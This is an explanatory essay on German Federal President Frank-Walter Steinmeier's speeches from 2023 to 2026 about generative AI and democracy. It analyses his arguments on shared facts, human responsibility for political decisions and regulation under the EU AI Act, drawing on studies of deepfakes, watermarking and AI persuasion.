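# Frank-Walter Steinmeier on artificial intelligence and democratic self-government after ChatGPT

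## The office and the speeches

Frank-Walter Steinmeier has been Federal President, Germany's head of state, since March 2017. A lawyer and Social Democrat born in 1956, he ran the chancellery under Gerhard Schröder and later served twice as foreign minister. He leaves office in 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Steinmeier* (2026). Since June 2023 he has spoken several times about generative AI and what it may do to a democracy. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound or video on request. His office does not give him the power to make AI policy.

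### What a Federal President can and cannot do

The drafters of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, had seen a powerful president help bring down the Weimar Republic, so they made the new office weak. A Federal Convention elects the president for five years and may re-elect him for one consecutive term. Half of its members sit in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and the state parliaments choose the other half. The president represents the country abroad, appoints the ministers the chancellor picks, and grants pardons. He can dissolve the Bundestag only in narrow circumstances, as Steinmeier did in December 2024 after Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a vote of confidence. Most of his formal acts take effect only when the chancellor or a minister countersigns them.

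The president cannot propose laws. Bills come from the government, members of the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The chancellor sets the general line of policy and each minister runs a ministry, and the president cannot give orders to either. His role in legislation is to sign federal laws, which cannot enter into force without his signature. Presidents have understood this task as checking whether a law is constitutional, whatever they think of its merits, and have refused to sign fewer than ten times since 1949. Steinmeier came close to refusing a 2020 act against online hate crime because the Federal Constitutional Court had meanwhile struck down similar rules on police access to user data. He signed it in March 2021, only after parliament had passed amendments to fix the problem.

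Steinmeier's signature is needed for only part of the law on AI. The main rules are in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which applies in Germany without his signature. He signs only the German legislation that puts it into practice. The digital minister argued for that legislation in parliament on 20 March 2026. His speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (Wildberger, 2026), opened with the story of a Munich founder whose first customer was an American company, because the legal framework there was quicker to deal with. *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" at a Berlin conference and pledged faster digitalisation. Steinmeier, who had spoken about AI and Europe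 the day before, could urge much the same thing but had no ministry to carry it out.

So he relies on speeches, and the law gives him a good deal of freedom in them. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint by the far-right NPD against President Joachim Gauck, who had called its supporters *Spinner*, roughly "nutcases". The judges ruled that a president may largely decide what he speaks about and in what words. He exceeds that freedom if he takes sides arbitrarily and plainly neglects his duty to hold the country together.

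At a memorial for the philosopher Jürgen Habermas on 19 June 2026, Steinmeier called a public space for reasoned argument part of the substance of a democratic state. He added that the duty to argue honestly in that space concerned him directly as a political speaker (Steinmeier, 2026, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier*; the government Bulletin gives all his speeches this title).

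It is hard to tell how much Steinmeier's speeches influence AI policy. The AI Act, at least, did not originate with him, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before his first major speech on generative AI.

### Generative AI and ChatGPT

Much of the AI that people met before 2022 sorted or scored existing things, for example by filtering spam, ranking search results or estimating whether a borrower would repay. A generative system makes new material. To generate text, developers use a very large collection of writing to train a program called a language model to predict the next fragment of a word from everything before it. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model answers a question by producing one fragment, adding it to the text and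 predicting the next. Further training, in which people rate the answers, makes the model able to hold a conversation. Image generators work differently, but they also learn from examples, typically captioned pictures.

Predicting the next fragment of text rewards likely continuations, which need not be true. A model can therefore produce false statements as fluently as correct ones, and readers cannot tell them apart from the prose alone. This problem matters for everything Steinmeier later said.

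The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. Language models had existed for years, but mostly specialists had used them. ChatGPT let anyone type a request in ordinary language and get back an essay, a poem or computer code. Almost a year later, the federal research ministry wrote in its action plan (BMBF 2023) that reports of new tools, abilities and risks were appearing almost daily, and that the extreme positions in the public debate (AI as cure-all, AI as danger to humanity) regularly drew the most attention.

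### The record from 2023 to 2026

What Steinmeier thinks about all this reaches the public by several routes, and they are not equally good evidence. The Bulletin prints his speeches in full. The Office of the Federal President, or Bundespräsidialamt, is his staff; it also answers press questions on his behalf. News agencies quote and paraphrase the one and the other. The main dates are these:

| Date | Occasion | Form of the text |
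|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2023 | Dinner for the Order Pour le mérite, Berlin | His speech, in full |
| 10 July 2024 | Forum Bellevue, Berlin | His speech, in full |
| 23 June 2026 | Dispute over politicians' use of AI for speeches and articles | Statement by his office, via the press |
| 28 June 2026 | Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting | His speech, in full |
| 1 November 2026 | Remarks on AI and Europe | News reports |

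The Order Pour le mérite for Sciences and Arts is a society of eminent scholars and artists from Germany and abroad. The president traditionally gives its members a dinner, and in *Bundespräsident Frank-Walter Steinmeier beim Abendessen* (2026), Steinmeier likened the Order to a universal scholar in the form of an organisation. When he addressed the members in June 2023, they had a professional stake in the new software. *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier* (2023) begins with their worries about what knowledge means when an algorithm can supposedly explain everything, and who the author is when a machine has helped to write a paper.

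He then turned to AI's consequences for democracy, which troubled him particularly "as Federal President". He asked how people can debate and decide if they can no longer rely on facts, and whether AI could or should take over political decisions from a government. He also discussed fake images and the need for a "digital general education", and called for ethical and legal rules with effective supervision. He said he did not see AI leading to the end of democracy or to a "minimal state".

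He closed with an anecdote about asking ChatGPT whether it might one day match the excellence of the people in the room. It answered, in essence, that it was not there yet but was learning so fast that it might surpass some aspects of human excellence. Steinmeier replied that AI was still mediocre, the average of its underlying data, "at least so far". He was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the description has become less accurate since, as his qualifier allowed.

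Bloomberg's *German President Steinmeier Warns of AI's Risk to Democracies* (2023) worked from the prepared text of the same speech and quoted him accurately on the main points, but it left out his reservations about the AI developers who were then warning about their own technology. It reported him as saying that potentially uncontrollable risks were coming and deserved attention. In the full text, Steinmeier first said that he could not judge why the developers were issuing such warnings. He noted that some people took them for marketing and others for an attempt to shift responsibility for serious harm onto politicians. He then said that the warning deserved "at least" attention. The summary therefore makes him seem more convinced by the developers than the full text does.

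Steinmeier mentioned AI again in passing on 3 November 2023, at a ceremony in Hamburg for the centenary of Rudolf Augstein, founder of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. He said that journalists, not an AI or algorithm, researched and wrote day and night.

Steinmeier discussed the digital public sphere at greatest length on 10 July 2024 at Forum Bellevue, a discussion series he hosts with the foundation ZEIT STIFTUNG BUCERIUS, normally at Schloss Bellevue, his official residence. The event's title, in his office's English version, was "The digital public sphere – do we need a new Enlightenment?" His guests were Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal.

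In his opening address, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier* (2024), Steinmeier borrowed a question from the journalist Frank Schirrmacher, who had died ten years earlier: had an age of "technological totalitarianism" begun, in which digital machines deprive people of their power to decide for themselves? Much of that worry was about the harvesting of personal data and predated ChatGPT. But Steinmeier listed what computers could now do (translate, imitate voices, write poems and essays, fake photographs) and said that ChatGPT's arrival at the end of 2022 had raised entirely new questions for the political public sphere.

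He organized his answer around understanding, responsibility and trust. On understanding, he cited Gutenberg, who wanted to sell printed matter in large quantities and ended up laying the ground for the modern age. He drew the lesson that inventions have side effects their makers do not intend, and that a society has to understand these in order to shape them. He also cited Kant and spoke of "digitale Mündigkeit" (digital maturity). On responsibility, he asked who decides what the future looks like and praised the AI Act as a sign that Europe does not avoid the question. On trust, he said that AI "massively" amplifies disinformation and argued for something like a seal of origin for information. He also wanted more research and faster application, and said that naive rejection would be as unwise as pure imitation.

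Steinmeier also discussed AI regulation and trustworthy AI with the legal scholar Michèle Finck at "Werkstatt des Wandels", another of his event series, according to AI Law Tübingen's *Michèle Finck Meets Frank-Walter Steinmeier*. The discussion left no text behind, so it is evidence only of his interest in the subject.

On 13 June 2026, Steinmeier spoke at the national final of a school debating contest. In the speech, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier* (Steinmeier, 2026), he blamed the design of social media algorithms for rewarding outrage over reflection. Those algorithms choose which posts people see and don't have to generate any content, so the speech reflects his views on public debate and relates only loosely to his views on generative AI.

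Ten days later, his office gave *Der Spiegel* a statement after reports that Mario Voigt, the minister-president of Thuringia, and Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister who had presented the AI legislation in March, had used AI to draft speeches and articles. Other outlets reported the statement under headlines such as *Steinmeier warnt vor KI-Missbrauch in der Politik* (2026). osna.fm's English account, *German President Warns Against Political Misuse of AI*, quotes the office as saying that the Federal President "is convinced" that every political statement, text or speech must be attributable to a human being. According to the office, he also believes that elected politicians should not be tempted to hand their own judgment to automatic text generation.

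The office also said that Steinmeier does not use AI to compose his speeches and that his staff use it only as "a research instrument", under internal guidelines. They do not let it draft any part of a speech or greeting. Staff write drafts in consultation with the relevant departments, and the president works from these. "His own words" therefore means words that he delivered and that appear under his name in the Bulletin, though he may not have composed every sentence alone.

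Steinmeier almost certainly approved of the statement, since a president's office would not announce his convictions without him. But his staff wrote the exact wording, in reply to a press enquiry about two named colleagues.

He soon confirmed part of it in person when he opened the 75th Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting on 28 June, a gathering of more than 70 laureates and 600 young researchers on Lake Constance. He devoted most of the speech to defending the freedom of science. In the passage on AI, Steinmeier (2026), in *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier*, spoke of "incredible possibilities" that people will, want to and must use. He also spoke of deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, which can destroy a person's reputation with a single post, and said that AI-generated content is used deliberately to undermine trust in democracy. He saw some democratic uses for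 AI too, such as countering disinformation and making public data easier for citizens to read. He called it decisive that people keep control and that AI remain a tool that supports human judgment and autonomy without replacing them.

That agrees with the office's statement on the place of human judgment, but it does not repeat the stricter rule about who may write a politician's text. The office is the only source for that rule. At the Order's dinner in 2023, he had told scholars and artists that AI was a further tool for them, "no more and no less". At Lindau he described keeping it a tool as a common goal, something that people would have to secure. A small change of wording between two occasions is weak evidence, but he sounds less certain at Lindau.

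The evidence for Steinmeier's remarks of 1 November 2026 is thinner. The news agency dpa-AFX, in *Steinmeier* (2026), paraphrased him as saying that Europe must catch up with the United States and China in AI if it wants a say in regulating it. The headline attributed to him the statement that Europe cannot say no to AI. A second report, *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026), quoted him as calling AI the "technology question of the 21st century" and reported a warning about the consequences for democratic societies. The agency's paraphrase is enough to establish his position on catching up, but not the reasoning behind it.

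### The three claims

Steinmeier's speeches contain three claims about generative AI and democracy. The first is that it can damage the shared facts that citizens and their representatives need to deliberate about what to do in common. He made this claim in 2023 and returned to it in 2024 and at Lindau. The second is that no machine can answer for a political decision or make it legitimate, so such decisions remain with human beings and, on the great public questions, with democratic institutions. He stated this most clearly in the 2023 speech, and the office's text of June 2026 extends the claim to political speech. The third is that elected institutions must set the rules for AI, because nobody elected the software or the companies that run it. He gave that reason in 2023 and developed the case for common European rules in 2024. The condition that Europe must first catch up comes from the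 press reports of November 2026.

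## Shared facts, digital literacy and the Enlightenment

In June 2023 Steinmeier put his worry about shared facts mostly as questions. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. People can debate and decide together only if they can rely on facts.
2. Generative AI produces plausible explanations and pictures that have little or nothing to do with reality, and it produces them fast, cheaply and in quantity.
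3. Corrections are often slow and seldom clear-cut, and they miss some of the people who saw the fake and passed it on.
4. So citizens lose the common ground they need for deciding.

The conclusion does not follow yet, because a country can contain many uncorrected fakes and still agree on the unemployment figure. The common ground gives way only if many people believe the fakes or stop believing accurate reports. Steinmeier seems to have had both in mind, since he also spoke of disinformation that discredits science and fact-based decisions. The political scientist Andreas Jungherr described the loss of belief more precisely in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (2023), writing that a mass of false material can lower people's general trust in political information even if no single item deceives them. This version of the worry is harder to refute, because it could be true even if few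 people fell for any given fake. It is also harder to prove, and Jungherr called such uses of AI speculative at the time.

Steinmeier raised one objection himself: people have faked and retouched photographs for about as long as photography has existed. He answered that almost anyone can now make a fake in seconds with an image generator and spread it without limit, and that the fakes keep getting better. He added that Google, given the words "Fake Foto", suggested creating one before it suggested detecting one. (Many of those searches are presumably for jokes.)

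Steinmeier is right that AI has made fakes easier to produce. A retoucher in 1930 needed a darkroom, skill and several hours. But forwarding a picture already took almost no effort before image generators existed, and AI has not given people more time to look at pictures. Easier production means more fakes, but it means more deceived people only if a shortage of fakes was limiting deception, and Steinmeier did not argue that it was.

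### The Pentagon image

Steinmeier's main example was about three weeks old. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building appeared on Facebook, with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), it then spread to Twitter, where the Russian state broadcaster RT and the financial site ZeroHedge posted it. An account called "Bloomberg Feed", unconnected to Bloomberg, also posted it. Steinmeier told his audience that officials had exposed the fake, but that it had already created a new reality on the financial markets: "die Börsenkurse brachen ein" (share prices collapsed).

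Stock markets dipped but did not collapse after the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by "a modest 0.3%", according to Marcelo (2023), in *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, an Associated Press fact check. Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023) reported a drop of 0.29 percent over a few minutes. The fact-checking site Snopes repeated a figure of 0.26 percent within four minutes of one prominent tweet, and said only that the fake "may have" caused the dip. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) put the fall at just 0.15 percent, with the index back in positive territory by 10:11. The local fire department tweeted its denial just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking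 site PolitiFact. If those times are right, the market had recovered before the authorities said anything.

WSB-TV (2023) reproduced a tweet that reported a much larger fall. The tweet, from a market newsletter called the Kobeissi Letter, said that the index had dropped 30 points and that a fake image had caused a $500 billion swing. The index stood near 4,190 that day, so 30 points would be about 0.7 percent, more than twice the fall the news agencies reported. Steinmeier's verb fits the newsletter's figure better than the agencies'. But he understated how widely the picture was viewed. He spoke of thousands of views, while Business Today counted over half a million for two tweets alone.

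The example supports his point about speed, though some of the reaction probably came from software. The newsletter's editor told Marcelo that trading programs turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. The example gives little support to his point about corrections, because RT and ZeroHedge deleted their posts and Facebook labelled the original as false. An explosion at a known address is extremely easy to check, and Steinmeier conceded that clarification is not always so quick.

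His German example is less famous but better. It was a computer-generated image, presented as a photograph, of furious, shouting men with black hair above a xenophobic slogan. Some of the men had too many limbs, but the picture had reached many channels before people noticed. It didn't show an event with a date and place that a fire department could deny, and viewers may stay afraid even after they learn that the men aren't real.

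### Kant, Schirrmacher and digital maturity

A year later, the emphasis had moved from the facts to the people who have to judge them. In *Digitale Öffentlichkeit*, his Forum Bellevue address in the year of Immanuel Kant's 300th birthday, Steinmeier (2024) asked what citizens can do to preserve their digital maturity.

The word he used, *Mündigkeit*, comes from Kant's 1784 essay *Answering the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* Kant defined enlightenment as a person's emergence from self-incurred immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*), and immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Immaturity is self-incurred when it is caused by a lack of resolve and courage rather than a lack of understanding. Kant blamed laziness and cowardice, and wrote that it is so comfortable to have a book that understands for us and a pastor who has a conscience for us. The German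 terms also have legal meanings. A person who is *mündig* is of age, and to *entmündigen* an adult is to put them under guardianship.

That second verb appears in the question about digital machines that Steinmeier borrowed from Schirrmacher, a former publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. *Technologischer Totalitarismus*, published in 2015 after Schirrmacher's death, named him as editor and included writers such as Shoshana Zuboff, Evgeny Morozov and Jaron Lanier. Steinmeier summarized its target as the companies' hidden harvesting of personal data, which they use against the user for consumption, control and manipulation. "Totalitarianism" is a strong word for this, because totalitarian states ruled by terror and allowed no rivals, while the companies compete and their customers can leave, with some trouble. Steinmeier kept the word as a question and gave a milder answer, that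 people are not at the mercy of the technology.

Kant's idea of immaturity does not fit easily with Schirrmacher's, because Kant's immature person could think for himself but finds it more convenient not to, while Schirrmacher's has a guardian forced on him. Steinmeier combined the two in one sentence, in which citizens "become" suppliers of data sets and "make themselves" dependent on technologies, business models and content that they do not properly understand. Kant would have recognized the people who make themselves dependent, but he would have had more trouble blaming them for what they do not understand. By understanding he meant the faculty, not knowledge of a particular system, but his excuse for people who lack it seems to apply here too, since users can hardly be at fault for failing to see through something a company hides.

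Kant partly allows for immaturity imposed by others, since his essay also describes guardians who supervise people and warn them that walking alone is dangerous. He thought few individuals would free themselves, but that a public would if it could reason openly. The two kinds of immaturity still need different remedies. Kant's call for courage suits someone who copies a chatbot's answer without checking it, but someone whose data a company has collected without his knowledge needs a law. Steinmeier asked for both wider media skills and better protection against abuse, so his programme is sounder than the Kant quotation he based it on.

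He also compared the internet to the printing press, as many do. Printing spread information, but also convictions and polemics. The Reformation is unthinkable without it, and so is the idea of democracy, which depends on widespread literacy and open dispute among informed people. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because several centuries passed between Gutenberg and mass literacy, and because a press only copies what somebody has written, while a language model also writes the text.

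### The remedies

In 2023 Steinmeier said that neither a single solution nor technology alone would provide a comprehensive fact check. The digital general education he proposed would teach everyone to check AI's answers instead of trusting them because they sound plausible.

Checking an answer means looking for the same fact in a source that does not depend on it. Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat checked the Pentagon picture in two ways. He noticed that the fence blended into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted an image or a first-hand account. Looking for visual errors is becoming less reliable as image generators improve, but generators cannot so easily supply other witnesses.

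*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), by Alexander Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with some 86,000 participants and found that people detect deepfakes by eye or ear with an average accuracy of about 56 percent, where guessing would give 50. For still images it was 53 percent. The generators in those studies are now several years old, and people would probably do worse with current ones. Teaching students to look for visual flaws such as extra fingers is therefore a waste of school hours.

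Looking things up works better, but it takes longer than a chatbot needs to make a claim. In one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a version of GPT-4o told to argue with facts made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and raters judged 62 percent of them accurate. Conversations across the experiments lasted nine minutes on average. Nobody checks that many claims in that time, so in practice a digitally mature person decides which sources to trust and checks the few claims that matter, which is a more modest ideal than thinking without another's guidance.

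Media education is meant to teach this. Steinmeier called it education for democracy and wanted people to be able to question sources critically on the basis of verifiable facts. But it reaches pupils first, and most voters left school long ago. It can also make people too sceptical. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Emma Hoes and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks and media literacy tips made people doubt true statements too. For someone worried about the loss of shared facts, this side effect is about as bad as the original problem.

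Steinmeier seems to have known that education takes a long time to have an effect. He quoted what he called Maria Ressa's patent remedy. In the long term, education matters most, and in the medium term, laws must restore the rule of law in the virtual world. In the short term it is "up to us", by which she meant collaborating, beginning with trust. The order is sensible, but the short-term stage depends on the trust whose decline is the problem.

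Journalists are supposed to expose malicious uses of AI, and Steinmeier wanted media that do not end up depending on AI for their own research. A newsroom can do what an individual cannot, such as ringing the fire department. But Jungherr expected cheap automated publishers to draw attention and advertising away from established ones. In November 2026 the Philadelphia outlet Billy Penn reported that it suspected bots of running some local news sites (quoted by Deck, 2026, on the same page as *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). One site had published stories under the names of at least three journalists who did not write them.

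Steinmeier's watermark was to become visible as soon as AI produced content, in both pictures and texts. For text, developers have settled on an invisible watermark. Often several words would do equally well, and a secret rule nudges the model's choice among them. A detector that uses the rule can then check whether the favoured words appear more often than expected by chance. According to Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, Anthropic has said that future Claude models will do this, without hidden characters or anything that identifies the user. The method needs enough words to count. After discussing a threshold with the major providers, the experts who drafted the EU's code on the subject set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words, so most social media posts fall below it. Rewriting a text weakens the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

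In 2024 Steinmeier proposed a seal of origin that would mark genuine content rather than fakes, but he did not describe a design. Existing systems, such as the C2PA standard that camera makers and media companies support, attach a cryptographic signature to a file when a camera takes the picture or a publisher releases it. Anyone can then test whether the file still matches the signature. An advantage over watermarks is that this works without forgers' cooperation. But for years to come most honest pictures will carry no seal, and platforms often strip the information from uploaded files. A seal can also identify who published something, but it does not show that the content is true.

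Somebody also has to issue the proof of identity. "Bloomberg Feed" was a paid account on Twitter, and the fake also spread through an account whose blue check mark suggested a tie to Bloomberg News. Twitter had begun selling a mark that readers still took for proof of identity, which helped the forger for a morning. States have also required identifying marks. In 1530 the imperial diet at Augsburg ordered printers to put their name and town on everything they printed, to make censorship easier.

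### What the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act now makes some of this compulsory. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally:

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Provider of a generative system | Mark text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them as artificial | Standard editing, such as spelling correction |
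| Deployer of a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | A lighter form of disclosure for evident art, satire or fiction |
| Deployer of text informing the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines go up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the label without a special tool, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. The law therefore requires Steinmeier's visible mark for deepfakes and an invisible one for nearly everything else. The Commission's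 voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a recognized way to comply and an optional EU icon. On 2 December, EU bodies were still working on common technical standards for the marks, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

The gap that matters most for Steinmeier's argument is that the Act doesn't cover people who make a deepfake in a personal capacity and post it on social media. Under these rules, the company behind the image generator would have had to mark the Pentagon picture, but the Facebook user who posted it would probably not have had to label it. Whether viewers saw a label would then have depended on whether Facebook and Twitter read the hidden mark and displayed it. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, says providers will need to work with platforms on this. He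 also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. If so, platforms that depend on engagement have a reason to display the mark in small print.

### Fakes, persuasion and elections

In 2024 Steinmeier cited the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which he said ranked AI-generated fake news, cyberattacks and disinformation ahead of extreme weather, polarization and armed conflict. He was right about disinformation. The report's two-year outlook ranked misinformation and disinformation first, followed by extreme weather and polarization. But cyber insecurity came fourth, and environmental risks led the ten-year outlook. The 2026 edition ranked geoeconomic confrontation first for the next two years and misinformation and disinformation second. These rankings show what surveyed experts worry about and do not measure harm. Steinmeier himself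 said that the report was by no means a prediction.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, against 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

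The finding on truth complicates Steinmeier's view. Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but the models do not seem to have persuaded people because their claims were false. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and as the number of claims rose, more of them were wrong.

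A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the emphasis on quantity. It compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it. Steinmeier had named plausibility, frequency and speed together in 2023. On this evidence, frequency and speed deserved more attention than he gave them.

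Both studies paid people to take part. Outside a study, voters can close the chat window, and according to the 2025 paper, it is unclear how many would sit through a demanding political conversation with a machine. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue from similar limits in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that fears about AI and elections are overblown. They say mass persuasion is hard, most people take little notice of political messages, and increasing the supply of misleading content does little to increase demand for it. They could also point to the 2024 elections, in which the predicted flood of decisive deepfakes did not arrive.

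Spending on AI-generated political ads has since grown sharply. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026 it had counted more than $137 million for the midterms, spent on 220 videos made at least partly with AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. More than 70 percent of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed a patchwork of state laws. Deck reported that the final count was $187 million and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

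These sums were spent on showing ads, some of which used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake. They don't measure how many voters believed anything false or changed their vote. They refute the view that campaigns would hardly use the technology, but they don't refute Simon and Altay's argument about persuasion, at least for advertising.

One of the ads bears directly on Steinmeier's remedies. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran a video in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue on God and gender. Paxton's campaign released the video openly, so a seal of origin would only have confirmed that it came from Paxton. A label might not have helped much either. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI may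 still absorb its message. He also said voters may be tempted to believe nothing because they don't know what to believe.

Jungherr had described this loss of trust in 2023, and also warned those who sound the alarm that the mere suspicion that someone is using AI to sway voters can weaken confidence in an election and give the losers a pretext for rejecting the result. A president who warns about AI therefore has to be careful when describing the scale of its effects, and Steinmeier was not careful when he discussed the Pentagon image.

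## Human judgment and responsibility for political decisions

Even with reliable facts, a government must still decide what it ought to do. In a June 2023 speech, Steinmeier also asked whether AI could or should make important political decisions for a government, since it supposedly knows much more and decides much faster. He answered no and gave two arguments, one about responsibility and one about data. They appear a few sentences apart and are easy to treat as one, but one has held up much better than the other.

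### Answering for a decision

Steinmeier granted that an algorithm may offer good or even just decisions. His objection was that it is "kein Subjekt" (not a subject), so it can neither answer for these decisions nor ever make them legitimate. Written out, with a first premise that he left unspoken, the argument is:

1. A binding political decision is legitimate only if somebody can answer for it to the people it binds.
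2. Only a subject can answer for a decision.
3. An algorithm is not a subject.
4. So an algorithm cannot make a political decision legitimate, however good the decision is.

This idea is much older than ChatGPT. In *Roboter-Republik*, Siepmann (2026) quotes a 1979 IBM manual, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

A "subject" in the legal sense does not need a mind. Courts fine limited companies, and creditors sue them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Although no such status was created, a legislature could presumably give an AI system a fund to pay damages from. This would compensate victims, but voters would still have no one to explain the decision to them and lose office if they were not persuaded. A company at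 least has directors whom a court can question.

A better objection is that algorithms already make binding decisions in Germany and hardly anyone minds. One formula turns votes into Bundestag seats, and another largely determines the yearly rise in state pensions. But these formulas are legitimate because parliament enacted them. Steinmeier can accept parliament's use of them, because he denied only that an algorithm confers legitimacy.

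Parliament could also read the formulas before adopting them, and anyone with a calculator can check the result, but nobody can read a language model that way. Steinmeier demanded that people be able to review any decision to which AI contributes ("Nachprüfbarkeit"), but he did not say what would count as a review. Running a large model again may reproduce its output without explaining it, and the reasons a model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer. A parliamentary question to the federal government (Bundesregierung) raised the possibility that authorities might introduce AI to save money before anyone has settled the rules on access to files, objections, error correction and liability.

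### What past data can decide

AI systems learn from past data, and Steinmeier said that yesterday's data and patterns alone are not an adequate basis for tomorrow's political decisions. He described democracy as a process of negotiating, learning, changing things, taking in dissent and arguing in a civilized way, rather than reproducing and automating decisions. He added that questions of value can "presumably" not be solved by mathematics or data alone.

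England had provided an example in 2020, when the pandemic forced the government to cancel school-leaving exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted teachers' grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's earlier results. The model lowered about two fifths of the grades, and a strong pupil at a weak school could lose a university place because earlier pupils had done badly. The government withdrew the grades after four days. Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", and Ofqual's head resigned.

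That model could do little except project the past. The premise is much weaker for current AI, and so is Steinmeier's remark in the same speech that AI was still mediocre. In July 2024, little more than a year later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That was silver-medal standard, and AI systems reached gold the following summer. The problems were new, so averaging earlier solutions would not have been enough, which shows that a system that learns from the past can still produce something new.

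AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language called Lean, so a computer can check every step. No program can check a political decision, such as a school budget, in this way. The Olympiad results therefore refute the idea that AI can only repeat its data, but they do not affect Steinmeier's point about values.

However, mathematics can answer a question of value once somebody has decided what counts and how much. An AI system could also propose those weights and would probably argue for them rather well, but people would still have to accept or reject them on behalf of everyone affected. The argument then rests on responsibility rather than data, and it would hold even if the machine were always right.

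### A council closes schools

Suppose a district council has too many primary schools for its pupils and asks an AI system for a plan. The system finds two that would work and recommends one.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings per year | €900,000 | €600,000 |
| Children who must travel further | 60 | 90 |
| Extra travel per child per day | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total extra travel in 190 school days | 9,500 hours | 5,700 hours |

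Plan A saves €300,000 more than Plan B, but the children spend 3,800 more hours on the bus, so the two plans break even at about €79 an hour. Plan A is better only if the council values an hour of a seven-year-old's time at less than that. Better data would improve the forecasts in the table, but the council could not use it to determine the right price. Adding up the hours also hides a second choice, about whether a long journey for a few children is worse than a short one for many.

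Suppose the councillors approve Plan A in ten minutes because the system recommended it. Their names are in the minutes, and the district can vote them out at the next election. But when a mother asks why her daughter must spend another 50 minutes a day on a bus, they can only say that the software advised it. "We would rather have the 79 euros" would be a brutal answer, but it would give her a reason. A recorded vote ensures only that somebody can be blamed, and Steinmeier's argument also requires that somebody has exercised judgment.

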